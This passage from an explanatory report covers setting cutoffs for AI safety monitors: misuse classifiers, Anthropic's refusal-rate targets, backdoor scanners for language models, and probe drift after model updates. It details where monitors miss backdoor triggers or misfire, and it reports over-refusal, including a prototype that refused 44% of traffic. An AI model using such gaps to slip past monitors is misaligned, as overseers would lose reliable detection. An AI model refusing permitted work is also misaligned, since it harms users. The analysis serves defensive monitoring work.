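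A third set of weights comes from the project's use of AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better programs. The search scored each probe by its worst weighted error, with a weight of 200 on false positives in ordinary traffic and 4 on misses. The ratio is again 50 to 1, but the score uses the worst error instead of the average. If only those two errors mattered, the search would tend to balance them, so that a miss rate of 10% went with a false positive rate of 0.2%. That balance doesn't depend on how many more attacks the probe would catch by allowing one more false positive, so the weights can't be read in the same way as measures of how bad each error is.

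The low weight on hard negatives also applies to a rate, not to individual errors. The ratio of 2 to 50 therefore doesn't mean that wrongly flagging a security professional matters only one twenty-fifth as much as wrongly flagging anyone else. If one harmless prompt in 1,000 is a hard negative, a false flag on such a prompt carries as much weight as about 40 false flags on ordinary ones. The researchers still accept frequent errors on hard negatives. In the final results, prompted Flash flagged 14% of the short ones and the selected probe flagged 7%. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether a flag blocks the reply or only prompts a closer look.

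### Limits on false positives

An operator can set a limit on the false positive rate and use the cutoff that catches the largest share of harmful exchanges within that limit. The operator then doesn't have to put a number on how bad a miss is. In the million-exchange example, a limit of 1% gives the low cutoff and a limit of 0.05% gives the high one.

*Gate AI* (2026), which evaluates a security detector for language models, uses a variant of this method. It searches for the cutoffs with the highest F1 score (which combines precision and recall) among those with a false positive rate of at most 1%. The paper describes the 1% limit as a deployment choice and justifies it on the grounds that above roughly this rate, users report alert fatigue and start to ignore or bypass the detector. That reason is relevant, but the number of alarms also matters.

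The same evaluation applies a single cutoff to every dataset. It then calculates how far the cutoff would have to move to give a 1% false positive rate on each data source, and reports the spread. A wide spread means the single cutoff is too strict for some sources and too lenient for others, even if the overall rate is exactly 1%.

A budget is popular partly because it is easy to check. When harmful exchanges are rare, nearly all flags in ordinary traffic are false, so the share of traffic flagged is close to the false positive rate. At the high cutoff in the example, 0.056% of traffic is flagged and the false positive rate is 0.05%. An operator can therefore set the cutoff without knowing the exact prevalence of harmful exchanges or having a realistic collection of attacks, although it still needs attacks to measure what the monitor catches.

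A budget can reject a monitor for a tiny excess, just as a cutoff can give nearly identical exchanges opposite verdicts. If the limit were 0.99% instead of 1%, the low cutoff in the example would fail, and the operator would have to use the high one, which catches 60% of harmful exchanges instead of 95%. A real classifier has many cutoffs between those two, so the loss would usually be smaller, but large jumps can still occur when many cases have similar scores or the test set is small. Kramár and colleagues sometimes used hard limits on false positives to compare their probes, but dropped them because the discontinuities were too confusing.

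A budget also implies a judgment about how bad a miss is compared with a false flag, even if nobody states it. An operator who could use either cutoff in the example but insists on a limit of 0.05% is acting as if a miss is less bad than 271 false flags. That may be right for crude insults but wrong for help with a nerve agent. An operator who took over a budget from someone else can check it by calculating the implied ratio.

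### How Anthropic set its refusal rates

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for what is allowed and forbidden. A flag stops the reply, so the user sees a false flag as a refusal.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, first tested a prototype designed to resist attack at almost any price. Its design and cutoffs led it to refuse about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which the researchers themselves called impractically high. They then built an improved version with one classifier for users' inputs and another for the model's outputs. They tried many pairs of cutoffs and kept the pair that blocked the most test attacks while staying within three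 limits:

- On conversations of several turns from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, the false positive rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points compared with the unguarded system.
- On single-turn requests from WildChat, the false positive rate could be at most 5%.
- On OR-Bench, a test made to find out whether models refuse too much, the false positive rate could rise by at most 5 percentage points.

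When Sharma and colleagues tried the improved system on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Two of the limits allowed rates of up to 5%, more than ten times that increase, so the limits were a poor forecast of what users would experience. The system blocked more than 95% of a set of test attacks that used methods absent from its training, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers.

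The later paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), uses a simpler and stricter target. For most comparisons, it sets each classifier's cutoffs to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, so no design can look safer just by refusing more of that dataset. Refusal rates still differed in production. The earlier pair of input and output classifiers refused 0.073% of Anthropic's real traffic, while a newer classifier that reads each reply together with the request refused 0.038%.

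| Refusal rate | Number refused per million exchanges |
|---|---|
| 44% (robust prototype, 2025) | 440,000 |
| 0.1% (target on WildChat) | 1,000 |
| 0.073% (input and output classifiers) | 730 |
| 0.038% (request and reply together) | 380 |

The newer classifier also looked safer. People Anthropic paid to break the systems found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the earlier system and two in 226,000 queries to the newer one, or about half as many per query. The size of the improvement is uncertain because two is a very small number and the classifiers protected different versions of Claude. If the improvement is real, the newer system is better on both kinds of error, and an operator could choose it without deciding how serious each kind is. The operator would still have to decide that when setting the cutoff. Lowering the newer classifier's cutoff until it refused 0.073% of real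 traffic, as the earlier system did, would catch more attacks.

Because a refusal rate includes correct refusals, it is an upper bound on the false positive rate, which is how often harmless users are refused. It doesn't show what share of refusals are mistakes, which also depends on how common misuse is.

A developer could also meet a strict overall limit on refusals while refusing a chemistry student quite often. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in false positives on chemistry questions than on general traffic. Cunningham and colleagues report that a probe they tested flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their other classifiers did, although they had set all of them to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. A separate limit for harmless scientific requests would prevent such frequent refusals, but the classifier would miss more attacks if attacks are hard to tell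 apart from those requests.

### What a default of 0.5 assumes

Many classifiers use 0.5 as their cutoff because nobody has chosen another number. Elkan explains that standard learning methods aim for the highest accuracy (the largest share of correct verdicts) and so decide at a probability of 0.5. By the cost rule, that is the right cutoff when a miss and a false flag are equally bad. The popular software library scikit-learn also uses 0.5 by default. Its documentation page *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* states that this is most likely not optimal for the task at hand.

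The trade-off implied by a misuse classifier's default cutoff of 0.5 depends on the mix of prompts in training. If the score is a true probability of harm, this cutoff treats a miss as exactly as bad as a false flag. But for the probe trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, a score of 0.5 means that the evidence favors neither label, so the chance of harm in real traffic is still one in 10,000. Flagging at that score makes sense only if a miss is at least as bad as 9,999 false flags.

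Youden's index, a common way to choose cutoffs in medicine, makes the same assumption without stating it. It selects the cutoff with the largest difference between the true positive rate and the false positive rate. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* shows that this implicitly treats a miss as a certain number of times worse than a false flag, and that the number depends on prevalence. It is 9,999 at a prevalence of one in 10,000 and nine at a prevalence of one in ten. According to the note, such ratios may not always match what decision makers want, and researchers should state openly how bad they consider each error. In the million-exchange example, the index is 0.94 for the low cutoff and about 0.60 for the high one, so using it would mean choosing the low cutoff without considering how bad a miss is.

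Tests of existing classifiers confirm that 0.5 is often a poor cutoff. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested safety classifiers on prompts and responses in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. For two models built for the task, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, the F1 score was highest at a cutoff of around 0.1 and fell as the cutoff rose. Changing the cutoff had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, a general-purpose model prompted to do the same job, which tended to flag too much. The researchers conclude that a fixed cutoff of 0.5 can make a classifier look considerably worse than it is.

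Their result doesn't make 0.1 a good cutoff for real traffic. Two of the benchmark's three parts contain balanced numbers of safe and harmful items, and F1 depends strongly on that balance. F1 equals 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives). In the million-exchange example, the low cutoff has an F1 of 0.019 and the high cutoff 0.18. If half of the exchanges were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, the low cutoff would have an F1 of 0.97 and the high cutoff 0.75. A developer who maximised F1 would therefore choose the low cutoff on a balanced test and the high cutoff on realistic traffic.

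*VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026) describes a classifier for malicious speech with a default cutoff of 0.2, which its developers chose by maximising F1 on validation data. On the test set, cutoffs of 0.2 and 0.5 had the same false positive rate of 0.15%, but 0.2 missed 2.00% of malicious clips and 0.5 missed 2.33%. The usual default of 0.5 was therefore worse on this test, regardless of the relative weight given to false positives and missed clips.

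Lowering the cutoff catches more malicious clips but also flags more harmless ones. At a cutoff of 0.1, the speech classifier missed 1.55% of malicious clips and flagged 0.45% of harmless ones. The paper recommends a cutoff of 0.15 or lower for high-security uses such as financial transactions. If half of all clips were malicious, moving from 0.2 to 0.1 would catch three more malicious clips for every two extra false flags. If one clip in 10,000 were malicious, each additional catch would come with about 6,700 extra false flags. The advice may still be right for a bank that faces very large losses, but we can't tell from the difference between the error rates alone.

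### Conventional cutoffs and arbitrary ones

Every cutoff discussed here is arbitrary in the sense that nothing in the exchanges themselves singles out that number. No fact about misuse makes a refusal rate of 0.1% correct and 0.12% wrong. But some cutoffs are still worse than others. A refusal rate of 44% would make a chat service useless to many of its customers, and a cutoff that never flagged anything would leave only the model's own training to stop weapons requests.

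A more serious complaint about a cutoff is that nobody had a reason for choosing it. One way to test this is to ask what would make the operator change it. An operator who considers one missed attack as bad as 1,000 false flags can answer that the cutoff should rise if attacks become rarer or reviews become more expensive, and fall if the model becomes capable of more dangerous help. An operator who uses 0.5 because it was the software's default can't answer, so that cutoff is arbitrary even if it happens to work. The first operator's cutoff is justified, though it is still conventional because a nearby value would work about as well.

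A report can use a conventional cutoff without stating how bad false alarms and misses are if its conclusion doesn't depend on the cutoff. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) compares how often different models show risky behaviour, using a default cutoff of 0.3. The paper repeats the comparison with cutoffs from 0.1 to 0.5, and the order of the models hardly changes. This justifies using 0.3 to rank models, but not relying on the detection rates at that cutoff, because the rates fell steadily as the cutoff rose. For one Qwen model, the rate fell from 87.4% to 49.7%. The paper recommends looking at several cutoffs before any high-stakes decision about deployment.

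The order of the Gemini monitors did change with the weights, so a similar check there would have shown that the choice of weights needed to be justified. The first check moves a single cutoff for all the models, while the second changes the weight given to a miss and sets a new cutoff for each probe. A developer choosing between misuse classifiers needs the second kind, because each candidate will run at its own cutoff.

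A developer can state how much harm it thinks each kind of error does and still be wrong. Nobody knows the average harm from missing a request for help with a weapon, since nearly all such requests lead to nothing and a very few could lead to mass deaths. The developer also decides how much weight to give a false flag, although much of the harm falls on the user who loses an afternoon's work. A toxicologist might reasonably give false flags more weight than the developer did. But if the developer has published the ratio of the two weights, as Kramár and colleagues did, the toxicologist can work out what it implies and argue for a different one. An outsider can't do this with an unexplained cutoff of 0.5, because there is no stated assumption to challenge.

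## Choosing the cutoff of a backdoor scanner

An operator has to know how often harmless cases score above a given cutoff to weigh misses against false flags or to cap the false positive rate. Ordinary traffic supplies plenty of harmless exchanges for a misuse classifier. But a backdoor scanner judges whole models, so the operator needs harmless models for comparison and may have only a handful.

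### Why whole models are harder to calibrate than prompts

A scanner that checks single inputs can be calibrated on the suspect model itself. The operator runs ordinary prompts through the model and sets the cutoff above nearly all of their scores. This works even if the model has a backdoor, because ordinary prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger. Obidov and colleagues use 40 prompts from a public instruction set for their adapter scanner, LoRAScan, and the setup takes about 12 seconds per adapter.

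A scanner of whole models produces one score per model, so each extra clean score requires another clean model. Someone has to train that model or be sure that nobody has tampered with it, and it has to resemble the suspect model. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* estimates that its method, which relies on 28 specially trained models, takes about a hundred times the resources needed to train one model.

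The false positive rate depends on the highest scores among clean models, and a small sample may include few or none of these. If 1% of clean models would score above a certain cutoff, a sample of 14 clean models has an 87% chance of containing none of them.

Input scanners pose a different problem because they make far more decisions than model scanners. At a false positive rate of 1%, a company that checks 100 clean models a year would wrongly flag about one a year, while a service that checks a million clean prompts a day would wrongly flag about 10,000 a day. Each wrongly flagged prompt usually does less harm, though, because the operator loses one reply rather than a whole model.

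### Distance from the median

LoRAScan sets its cutoff from the median of the clean scores and their typical distance from it:

1. Score the clean prompts and find the median score, m.
2. Find each score's distance from m. The median of these distances is the median absolute deviation (MAD).
3. Set the cutoff at τ = m + λ × MAD, where λ controls how strict the scanner is.

Suppose five clean prompts score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. The median is 3, and the distances from it are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 7, so their median, the MAD, is 1. With λ = 4.45, the cutoff is 7.45. If the highest score were 100, the cutoff would be the same. This is useful when the calibration set may contain a few poisoned cases, since they can't raise the cutoff. But when every case is known to be clean, the cutoff still doesn't rise to cover the high scores that cause false flags.

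Obidov and colleagues chose a cutoff of 4.45 by assuming that clean scores follow a normal distribution. The standard deviation would then be about 1.48 times the MAD, so 4.45 MADs would equal three standard deviations, and only about 0.13% of clean prompts should score higher. In their tests, LoRAScan flagged 3.41% of 12,475 clean prompts, or about 425 instead of the predicted 17. For adapters built on Llama-2, the rate was 0.2% in one of the three tasks and 7.3% in another.

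Sampling error explains only part of this. Even if the scores were normally distributed, estimating the median and the MAD from 40 prompts would raise the expected false positive rate to roughly 0.5%. The clean scores may have a longer upper tail than a normal distribution, or the test prompts may have differed from the calibration prompts. The researchers also used the same 40 prompts to pick the steadiest 5% of the adapter's parts to monitor, and those parts may be less steady on new prompts. An operator could avoid assuming a normal distribution by measuring the false positive rate on a few thousand fresh prompts and adjusting λ.

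Neural Cleanse, an early backdoor scanner for image classifiers, compared the classes within a single model, so it didn't need a collection of clean models. For each class, it searched for the smallest pattern that would make the model assign any image to that class, and it treated an unusually small pattern as a sign of a backdoor. The cutoff was 2 units below the median pattern size, where one unit is 1.48 median absolute deviations (MADs). If the pattern sizes of clean classes were normally distributed, about 2.3% of those classes would pass this cutoff by chance. A clean model with ten classes would then have about a 21% chance of being falsely flagged, if the classes were independent.

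Comparing classes also fails when no class stands out from the rest. In the mystery-shopping study, SODA, another scanner that looks for outlying classes, did little better than chance on image classifiers in which all ten classes had backdoors.

### A quantile of clean prompts

An operator can set the cutoff by counting clean scores directly, without assuming they follow a normal distribution. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that write by filling in many blanks at once. Its scanner hides each token of a prompt in turn and measures how much the model's predicted answer changes. It multiplies this change by a number that is high when the rest of the prompt makes the token unlikely. A trigger tends to be both influential and out of place, which makes its product high, so the scanner uses the highest product as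 the prompt's score.

For a target false positive rate α and N clean prompts, the cutoff is the kth-highest score, where k is α × N rounded up. In the paper's main accuracy tests, α is 5% and N is 50, so α × N is 2.5 and the cutoff is the third-highest score. The score of a new clean prompt from the same source is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 gaps around the 50 sorted scores. Three of those gaps lie above the cutoff, so the expected false positive rate is 3/51, or 5.9%, slightly above the target.

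On models without backdoors, Wang and colleagues measured false-positive rates of 5.2% to 7.6% on clean prompts that they had not used for calibration. In another test, they calibrated on 250 prompts and measured a rate of 4.6% overall, 2.4% for the shortest prompts and 7.0% for a group of medium length. These rates are much closer to the 5% target than LoRAScan's were to its target of 0.13%, but 5% is also a much easier target. In live traffic, a 5% rate would mean flagging one harmless prompt in 20.

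A lower target for the false-positive rate requires more clean prompts. With 50 clean prompts, targets of 1% and 0.1% both set the cutoff at the highest score, which gives an expected false-positive rate of about 2%. An expected rate of 0.1% would require 999 clean prompts. Collecting that many prompts is easy, but collecting that many clean models to set a cutoff for a model scanner is not.

A cutoff from one model also can't be reused for another. Across the 40 backdoored models in the study, the calibrated cutoffs ranged from 0.018 to 1.348, a 75-fold difference.

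### Where clean and triggered scores overlap

Clean prompts are enough to set a scanner's false positive rate, but they don't show how many triggers it will catch. That depends on how far apart the scores of triggered and clean prompts are, which *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) works out for one kind of scanner. Many services speed up a large model by having a small draft model propose the next few tokens, which the large model accepts or rejects. SpecGuard's score is the share of checked tokens that the large model accepts. When a trigger sets off a backdoor in the large model, a clean draft model keeps proposing an ordinary answer, so the large model usually rejects more of its tokens.

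The scanner subtracts the average acceptance rate on clean traffic and divides by the standard deviation. It flags answers whose rate is unusually low.

The size of the drop depends on how much the models' predictions for the next token differ. Wen and colleagues measure this with total variation distance, which is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions that have no token in common. The acceptance rate is 1 minus the distance between the two models. Write B for the distance between the large model's normal and triggered predictions, and M for the normal distance between the large model and the draft model. The researchers prove that

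drop in acceptance rate ≥ B − 2M

If B is 0.8 and M is 0.1, the acceptance rate is normally 0.9 and falls by at least 0.6 when the backdoor is triggered. With a worse draft model, for which M is 0.3, the guaranteed drop is only 0.2. If B also falls to 0.5, the formula gives −0.1 and guarantees no drop, although the rate may still fall. Overlap is therefore most likely when the backdoor changes the answer only slightly or when the draft model already predicts the large model poorly. The rate can even rise if the draft model has partly learned the triggered behaviour. Wen and colleagues recommend flagging both unusually high and unusually low rates when the operator can't rule this out.

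Scores are also noisier on short answers. Suppose the large model accepts 70% of draft tokens on clean prompts and 50% on triggered ones, each independently. The clean acceptance rate then has a standard deviation of about 0.10 over 20 checked tokens and about 0.03 over 200. A cutoff set three standard deviations below the clean average at each length would catch fewer than one in five of the 20-token triggered answers but nearly all of the 200-token ones.

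### The highest score among clean models

An operator with only a few clean models can use the highest score among them as the cutoff. If a new clean model comes from the same kind of training as these n models, its score is equally likely to hold any rank among the n + 1 scores, so it has a 1/(n + 1) chance of scoring highest and being falsely flagged.

| Clean models used to set the cutoff | Expected false positive rate | Expected false flags among 500 clean models |
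|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 250 |
| 5 | 17% | 83 |
| 14 | 6.7% | 33 |
| 99 | 1% | 5 |
| 9,999 | 0.01% | 0.05 |

These are averages, and an unlucky set of clean models can give a much worse result. By the 3/n rule, an operator would need about 300 clean models to be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below 1%.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* uses this rule for a scanner that never runs the suspect. The scanner needs the base model that the suspect came from and some clean fine-tunes of that base, meaning copies that someone has trained further on harmless data. It computes the score in four steps:

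1. Subtract the weights of one clean fine-tune, the reference, from the suspect's weights.
2. For every token in the vocabulary, measure how strongly this difference acts on the token at several early layers.
3. Make the same measurement on pairs of clean fine-tunes. Subtract their average from the suspect's value for each token and divide by their standard deviation.
4. Take the highest result over all tokens and layers.

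The third step is necessary because any two fine-tunes of the same base model alter it in similar ways. In the raw measurement, the token rankings of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. The cutoff is the highest score among clean models that the scanner hasn't used in the other steps. The operator therefore needs one clean model as the reference, at least five for the comparison and additional ones for the cutoff.

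At this cutoff, the scanner flagged every backdoored model in the study, but the margins were smaller for models outside the family used to develop the method.

| Model family | Scores of backdoored models, as multiples of the cutoff |
|---|---|
| SmolLM2 (used for development) | 2.2 to 12.3 |
| GPT-2 | 1.96 to 6.95 |
| Qwen | 1.34 to 4.52 |

The Qwen cutoff rests on a single clean model, so the next clean Qwen model would have about an even chance of being falsely flagged. The paper's report of no false positives for Qwen is weak evidence, because the clean model that sets a cutoff can't exceed it. The study also compared two clean models at the same group of weights, and their highest scores differed by a factor of 2.3 to 3.0. If scores for whole Qwen models vary even half as much, a different clean model could have put the cutoff above the weakest backdoor's score.

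### Clean models with unusual training

The chance of 1/(n + 1) no longer holds if the suspect model was trained differently from the comparison models. For example, the two clean models that narrowly exceeded the cutoff in the fine-tune study were trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. The study had previously measured false positives only on models trained in the same way as the comparison models.

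The likely reason is the subtraction in the first step. Suppose ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights by 8 units in a direction that all fine-tunes of this base share. Subtracting one ordinary fine-tune from another cancels that movement. But if a clean suspect has moved only 2 units because it was trained at a low learning rate, 6 units remain, and the scanner finds a large difference even though the suspect has no backdoor.

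The study's remedy, a normalised statistic, puts all the changes on the same scale before subtracting them. At each group of weights, it takes the model's total change from the base, D, and its overall size, ‖D‖. It then computes

D′ = D × (median size of the change in clean models) / ‖D‖

In the example, normalising would scale the suspect's 2 units up to 8 if the rest of its change had shrunk in proportion, and the shared movement would cancel again. With the normalised statistic, the scanner flagged none of six clean models, down from two. It still flagged every backdoored model in a run of 50 suspects. The score of one model trained at twice the usual rate fell from 23 times the cutoff to 11 times.

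The paper recommends the normalised version, which does seem clearly better than the original. But zero false flags among six clean models is compatible with a false positive rate as high as 39%. Rescaling also corrects only the size of a change, and unusual training may alter its direction too. Somewhat reassuringly, an earlier version of the method could still identify part of the trigger when the comparison models had learned an unrelated task. However, the study's models had at most about half a billion parameters, and all the backdoors produced the same kind of misbehaviour on one artificial task.

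### Youden's J and known poisoned models

An operator who also has models with known backdoors can look for the cutoff that best separates those models from clean ones. The mystery-shopping study does this for image classifiers. In its scenario, a consumer authority orders a model from a training company and checks whether the company has added a backdoor. The authority supplies the data and the training instructions, so it can train its own comparison models, 14 clean and 14 poisoned.

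It then chooses the cutoff with the highest Youden's J, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. J is 1 for perfect separation and averages 0 for random guessing. Suppose the clean models score up to 1.4 and the poisoned ones score 2.0 or more. Every cutoff between those values has a J of 1, and the researchers take the midpoint, 1.7. A clean model that later scores 1.5 passes, though a cutoff at 1.4 would have flagged it. Setting the cutoff above the highest clean score is justified only if real backdoors score about as high as the ones the authority made.

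When the two groups overlap, J has the same drawback as it does for misuse classifiers, because it doesn't account for prevalence or the harm from each kind of error. If one model in 100 has a backdoor, choosing the cutoff by J means accepting up to 99 more false flags for each extra backdoor caught. That could be right for a scanner whose flags lead to an easy second test. The researchers say an authority could use another measure that fits its preferences.

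Their method reached a J of 1 in many of the settings they tried. They calculate that 28 correct verdicts out of 28 show, with 95% confidence, only that J is at least 0.80. With no false flags on the 14 clean models, the false positive rate could still be as high as 19%. In a harder test with more varied backdoors, J averaged 0.68 when the authority calibrated on 28 models and 0.72 when it used 180. Since the extra models helped so little, most errors probably came from overlapping scores rather than a badly placed cutoff.

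Unusual training can cause false flags here too. The researchers warn that a company could easily fail the test if it trained for fewer rounds than agreed, to save money or through carelessness. They argue that catching this isn't necessarily a flaw, because undertraining also harms customers. That is reasonable if the authority reports that the model differs from what it ordered, but not if it accuses the company of planting a backdoor.

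### Screening 500 checkpoints

Suppose a company screens 500 checkpoints, or saved copies of models, from a public repository. If all of them are clean and the false positive rate is 1%, the company should expect 500 × 0.01 = 5 false positives. If the errors are independent, the chance of having none is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Related checkpoints may be wrongly flagged together, so one developer who always uses a low learning rate could account for most of the flags.

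If two of the 500 models have backdoors and the scanner catches 90% of backdoors, the company should expect 1.8 correct flags and about 5 false ones, so only about a quarter of the flags would be correct. To keep the chance of even one false flag at 5%, the scanner would need a false positive rate of about 0.01% per model. Reaching that rate by setting the cutoff at the highest clean score would take about 10,000 clean models, which isn't feasible for most companies.

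A second check of a different kind is more practical. Repeating the same scan won't help, because a clean model with unusual weights will get the same high score. A scanner that identifies a possible trigger gives an investigator something to test. The fine-tune scanner's top candidate was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in its main test, which covered two model families. An investigator can put the candidate into prompts on an isolated machine and see whether the model's behaviour changes. A change would be strong evidence of a backdoor, but the lack of one would be inconclusive because the scanner identifies only one token and the trigger may be a longer phrase.

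*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* also reports that a scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues, which runs the suspect model, found 36 of 41 backdoored models (88%) with no false positives. This appears to be the Microsoft scanner that returns a ranked list of possible triggers, so an investigator could test its candidates in the same way. The number of clean models in the test determines how well that result predicts false positives over 500 checkpoints. With ten clean models, for example, the false positive rate could still be as high as 26%.

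If the second check is inconclusive, the company can still use the flagged adapter and scan its inputs. Obidov and colleagues propose their input scanner partly because rejecting a prompt is a smaller loss than discarding an adapter that may be clean. At the false positive rate in their tests, the company would reject about one harmless prompt in 29.

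## Keeping the cutoff valid when the traffic or the model changes

An operator chooses a cutoff for particular traffic, a particular model and a particular version of the monitor. All three can change while the cutoff stays the same. Drift is the general name for a change in traffic or in the monitored model that alters what a fixed cutoff does. The right response depends on what has changed:

- **The mix of cases.** If harmful cases simply become rarer, only precision falls. If the harmless cases become harder, for instance because more security professionals join a service, the false positive rate rises too. Differences in the mix may also explain why Anthropic's classifiers refused different shares of WildChat and of production traffic.
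- **The monitored model.** An activation probe reads the model's internal numbers, so an update changes its inputs even when users send the same prompts. A backdoor scanner has a similar problem with clean models from unusual training.
- **The monitor itself.** A retrained classifier may score a prompt 0.6 where the old one scored it 0.8, so the old cutoff no longer flags the same prompts.

### How a small shift multiplies false flags

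Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of harmful prompts follow a curve of the same width with a mean of 3. A cutoff of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless prompts and 75% of the harmful ones. A model update then moves every score by the same amount.

| Shift in all scores | False positive rate | True positive rate | AUROC |
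|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.2% | 57% | 0.983 |
| None | 1.0% | 75% | 0.983 |
| +0.5 | 3.4% | 88% | 0.983 |
| +1.0 | 9.2% | 95% | 0.983 |

The AUROC stays the same because the shift doesn't change the order of the scores. The false positive rate more than triples after a shift of half a standard deviation, because the tail of a bell curve thins out quickly, so many more harmless prompts lie just below the cutoff than above it. The effect is stronger for stricter cutoffs. The same shift multiplies a false positive rate of 10% by 2.2 and a rate of 0.1% by 4.8.

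A model update can easily shift all of a probe's scores by the same amount. If the update adds the same vector d to every activation x, the raw score w·x + b becomes w·x + w·d + b, so every prompt's score moves by w·d, whether or not the prompt is harmful.

A change in the spread of scores can also raise the false positive rate. If the standard deviation of the harmless scores grows by 20% and nothing else changes, the false positive rate rises to 2.6%, while the AUROC falls only to 0.973.

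### Frozen probes and 16 model updates

Shire and Kim (2026) measured this effect on real models in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each cutoff to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then replaced the underlying model without changing the probe or the cutoff.

The researchers studied 16 updates to public models with up to 9 billion parameters, in two groups. The first group has seven updates. Six turn a base model, which only continues text, into one that follows instructions, and the other is a new version of a base model. The researchers also ran two of the seven on a second dataset, for a total of nine tests. The second group has nine updates, mostly to models that already follow instructions. Four are new releases and five are single steps in a model's later training.

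A cutoff failed if its false positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. Cutoffs failed in eight of the nine tests in the first group and three of the nine in the second. In ten of these 11 failures, the monitor flagged too many harmless prompts. The table shows five of the 18 tests.

| Update | False positive rate multiplied by | Harmful prompts caught, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
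|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 40%, 79% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41%, 68% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42%, 57% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| OLMo 2 7B, one later training step | 1.05 | 83%, 84% | 0.986, 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74%, 37% | 0.978, 0.973 |

In the first row, the average false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The multiplier of 17.4 is slightly higher than the ratio of those averages because it is the average of the ratios from 1,000 random splits of the data. In the last row, the monitor flagged almost no harmless prompts after the update, but it missed far more harmful ones. An operator who watched only for complaints about false flags might have thought the monitor had improved.

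No AUROC in the 18 tests changed by more than 0.0058, so a developer who checked only that number would have found nothing wrong.

The two-fold criterion is itself a yes-or-no cutoff on a graded quantity. Shire and Kim chose it after seeing the first scores, and in four of the 11 failures the range across random splits included a ratio of exactly two. An update to Qwen2.5 that raised the false positive rate by 58% didn't count as a failure. With a looser target of 5%, the cutoff failed in six of the 18 tests. Five tests no longer counted as failures because their ratios fell from between 2.1 and 3.2 at the 1% target to between 1.6 and 1.8 at 5%. This fits the bell-curve example, in which the same shift multiplies a higher false positive rate by a smaller factor.

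The results also don't show that turning a base model into an instruction-following one is riskier than a later update. The researchers gave every model in the first group plain prompts, but in the second group they put prompts for instruction-following models in each model's own chat format. The gap between eight failures and three could come from the type of change or from the prompt format.

A smaller experiment suggests that the training data matters. The researchers fine-tuned one base model, Mistral 7B, on either general instructions or examples about safety. After 25 training steps, the false positive rate at the worst-affected layer was 1.6 times its target with the general data and 21 times its target with a safety dataset. The safety training appears to have moved harmless prompts towards the side the probe treats as harmful. Each fine-tune was run only once, so the size of the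 gap is uncertain, but developers shouldn't assume that a safety monitor's false positive rate will stay the same after a safety update.

### Detecting the failure without new labels

Shire and Kim could explain most of the changes in the false positive rate with just the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores. They shifted and stretched the scores from before each update to match the new mean and standard deviation, then calculated the false positive rate. The result matched the real change to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 tests. The real rate moved by more than a factor of 1.5 in 22 of the tests. The method matched 17 of those, but only nine when it adjusted the mean alone.

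A developer can detect a failed cutoff by keeping the harmless prompts that set it, running them through the updated model and counting how many reach the old cutoff. Across 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer, this count identified 94% of the failures and correctly passed 89% of the cutoffs that still worked. A rule based on AUROC identified 2% of the failures. A general statistical test for any change in the scores identified 97%, but it also flagged nearly half of the cutoffs that still worked.

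### When the probe's direction goes out of line

The AUROC can also fall after an update, and then a new cutoff isn't enough. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested 2,520 combinations of model, probe and update. The probes were meant to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data and prompts that a model should refuse. The models were Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. The updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it needs fewer computing resources to run, and fine-tuning through small adapters.

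Quantization lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of 840 cases, and the AUROC never ended below 0.70, the level at which Duan considers a probe unusable. Falls of that size occurred in 43% of cases after fine-tuning with ordinary adapters and in 54% after fine-tuning on top of a quantized model. About 14% of fine-tuned cases ended below 0.70. Across all updates, 57% of the personal-data probes had a large fall, compared with 8% of the refusal probes.

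The fine-tuned models usually still contained the signal. New probes that Duan trained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. The old probe adds up activations with fixed weights, so it measures along only one direction. Fine-tuning had turned the difference between the two kinds of prompt partly away from that direction.

Predicting the fall can help a developer with many probes decide which to recheck first, but it doesn't replace testing the updated probes. Duan trained a predictor that uses facts available before anyone tests the update, such as the type of update, the layer and how widely the probe separated the two classes. For a type of update the predictor had never seen, its ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the actual ranking, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For an unseen model, the advantage was only about 0.03, which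 is unsurprising because the study included only two models.

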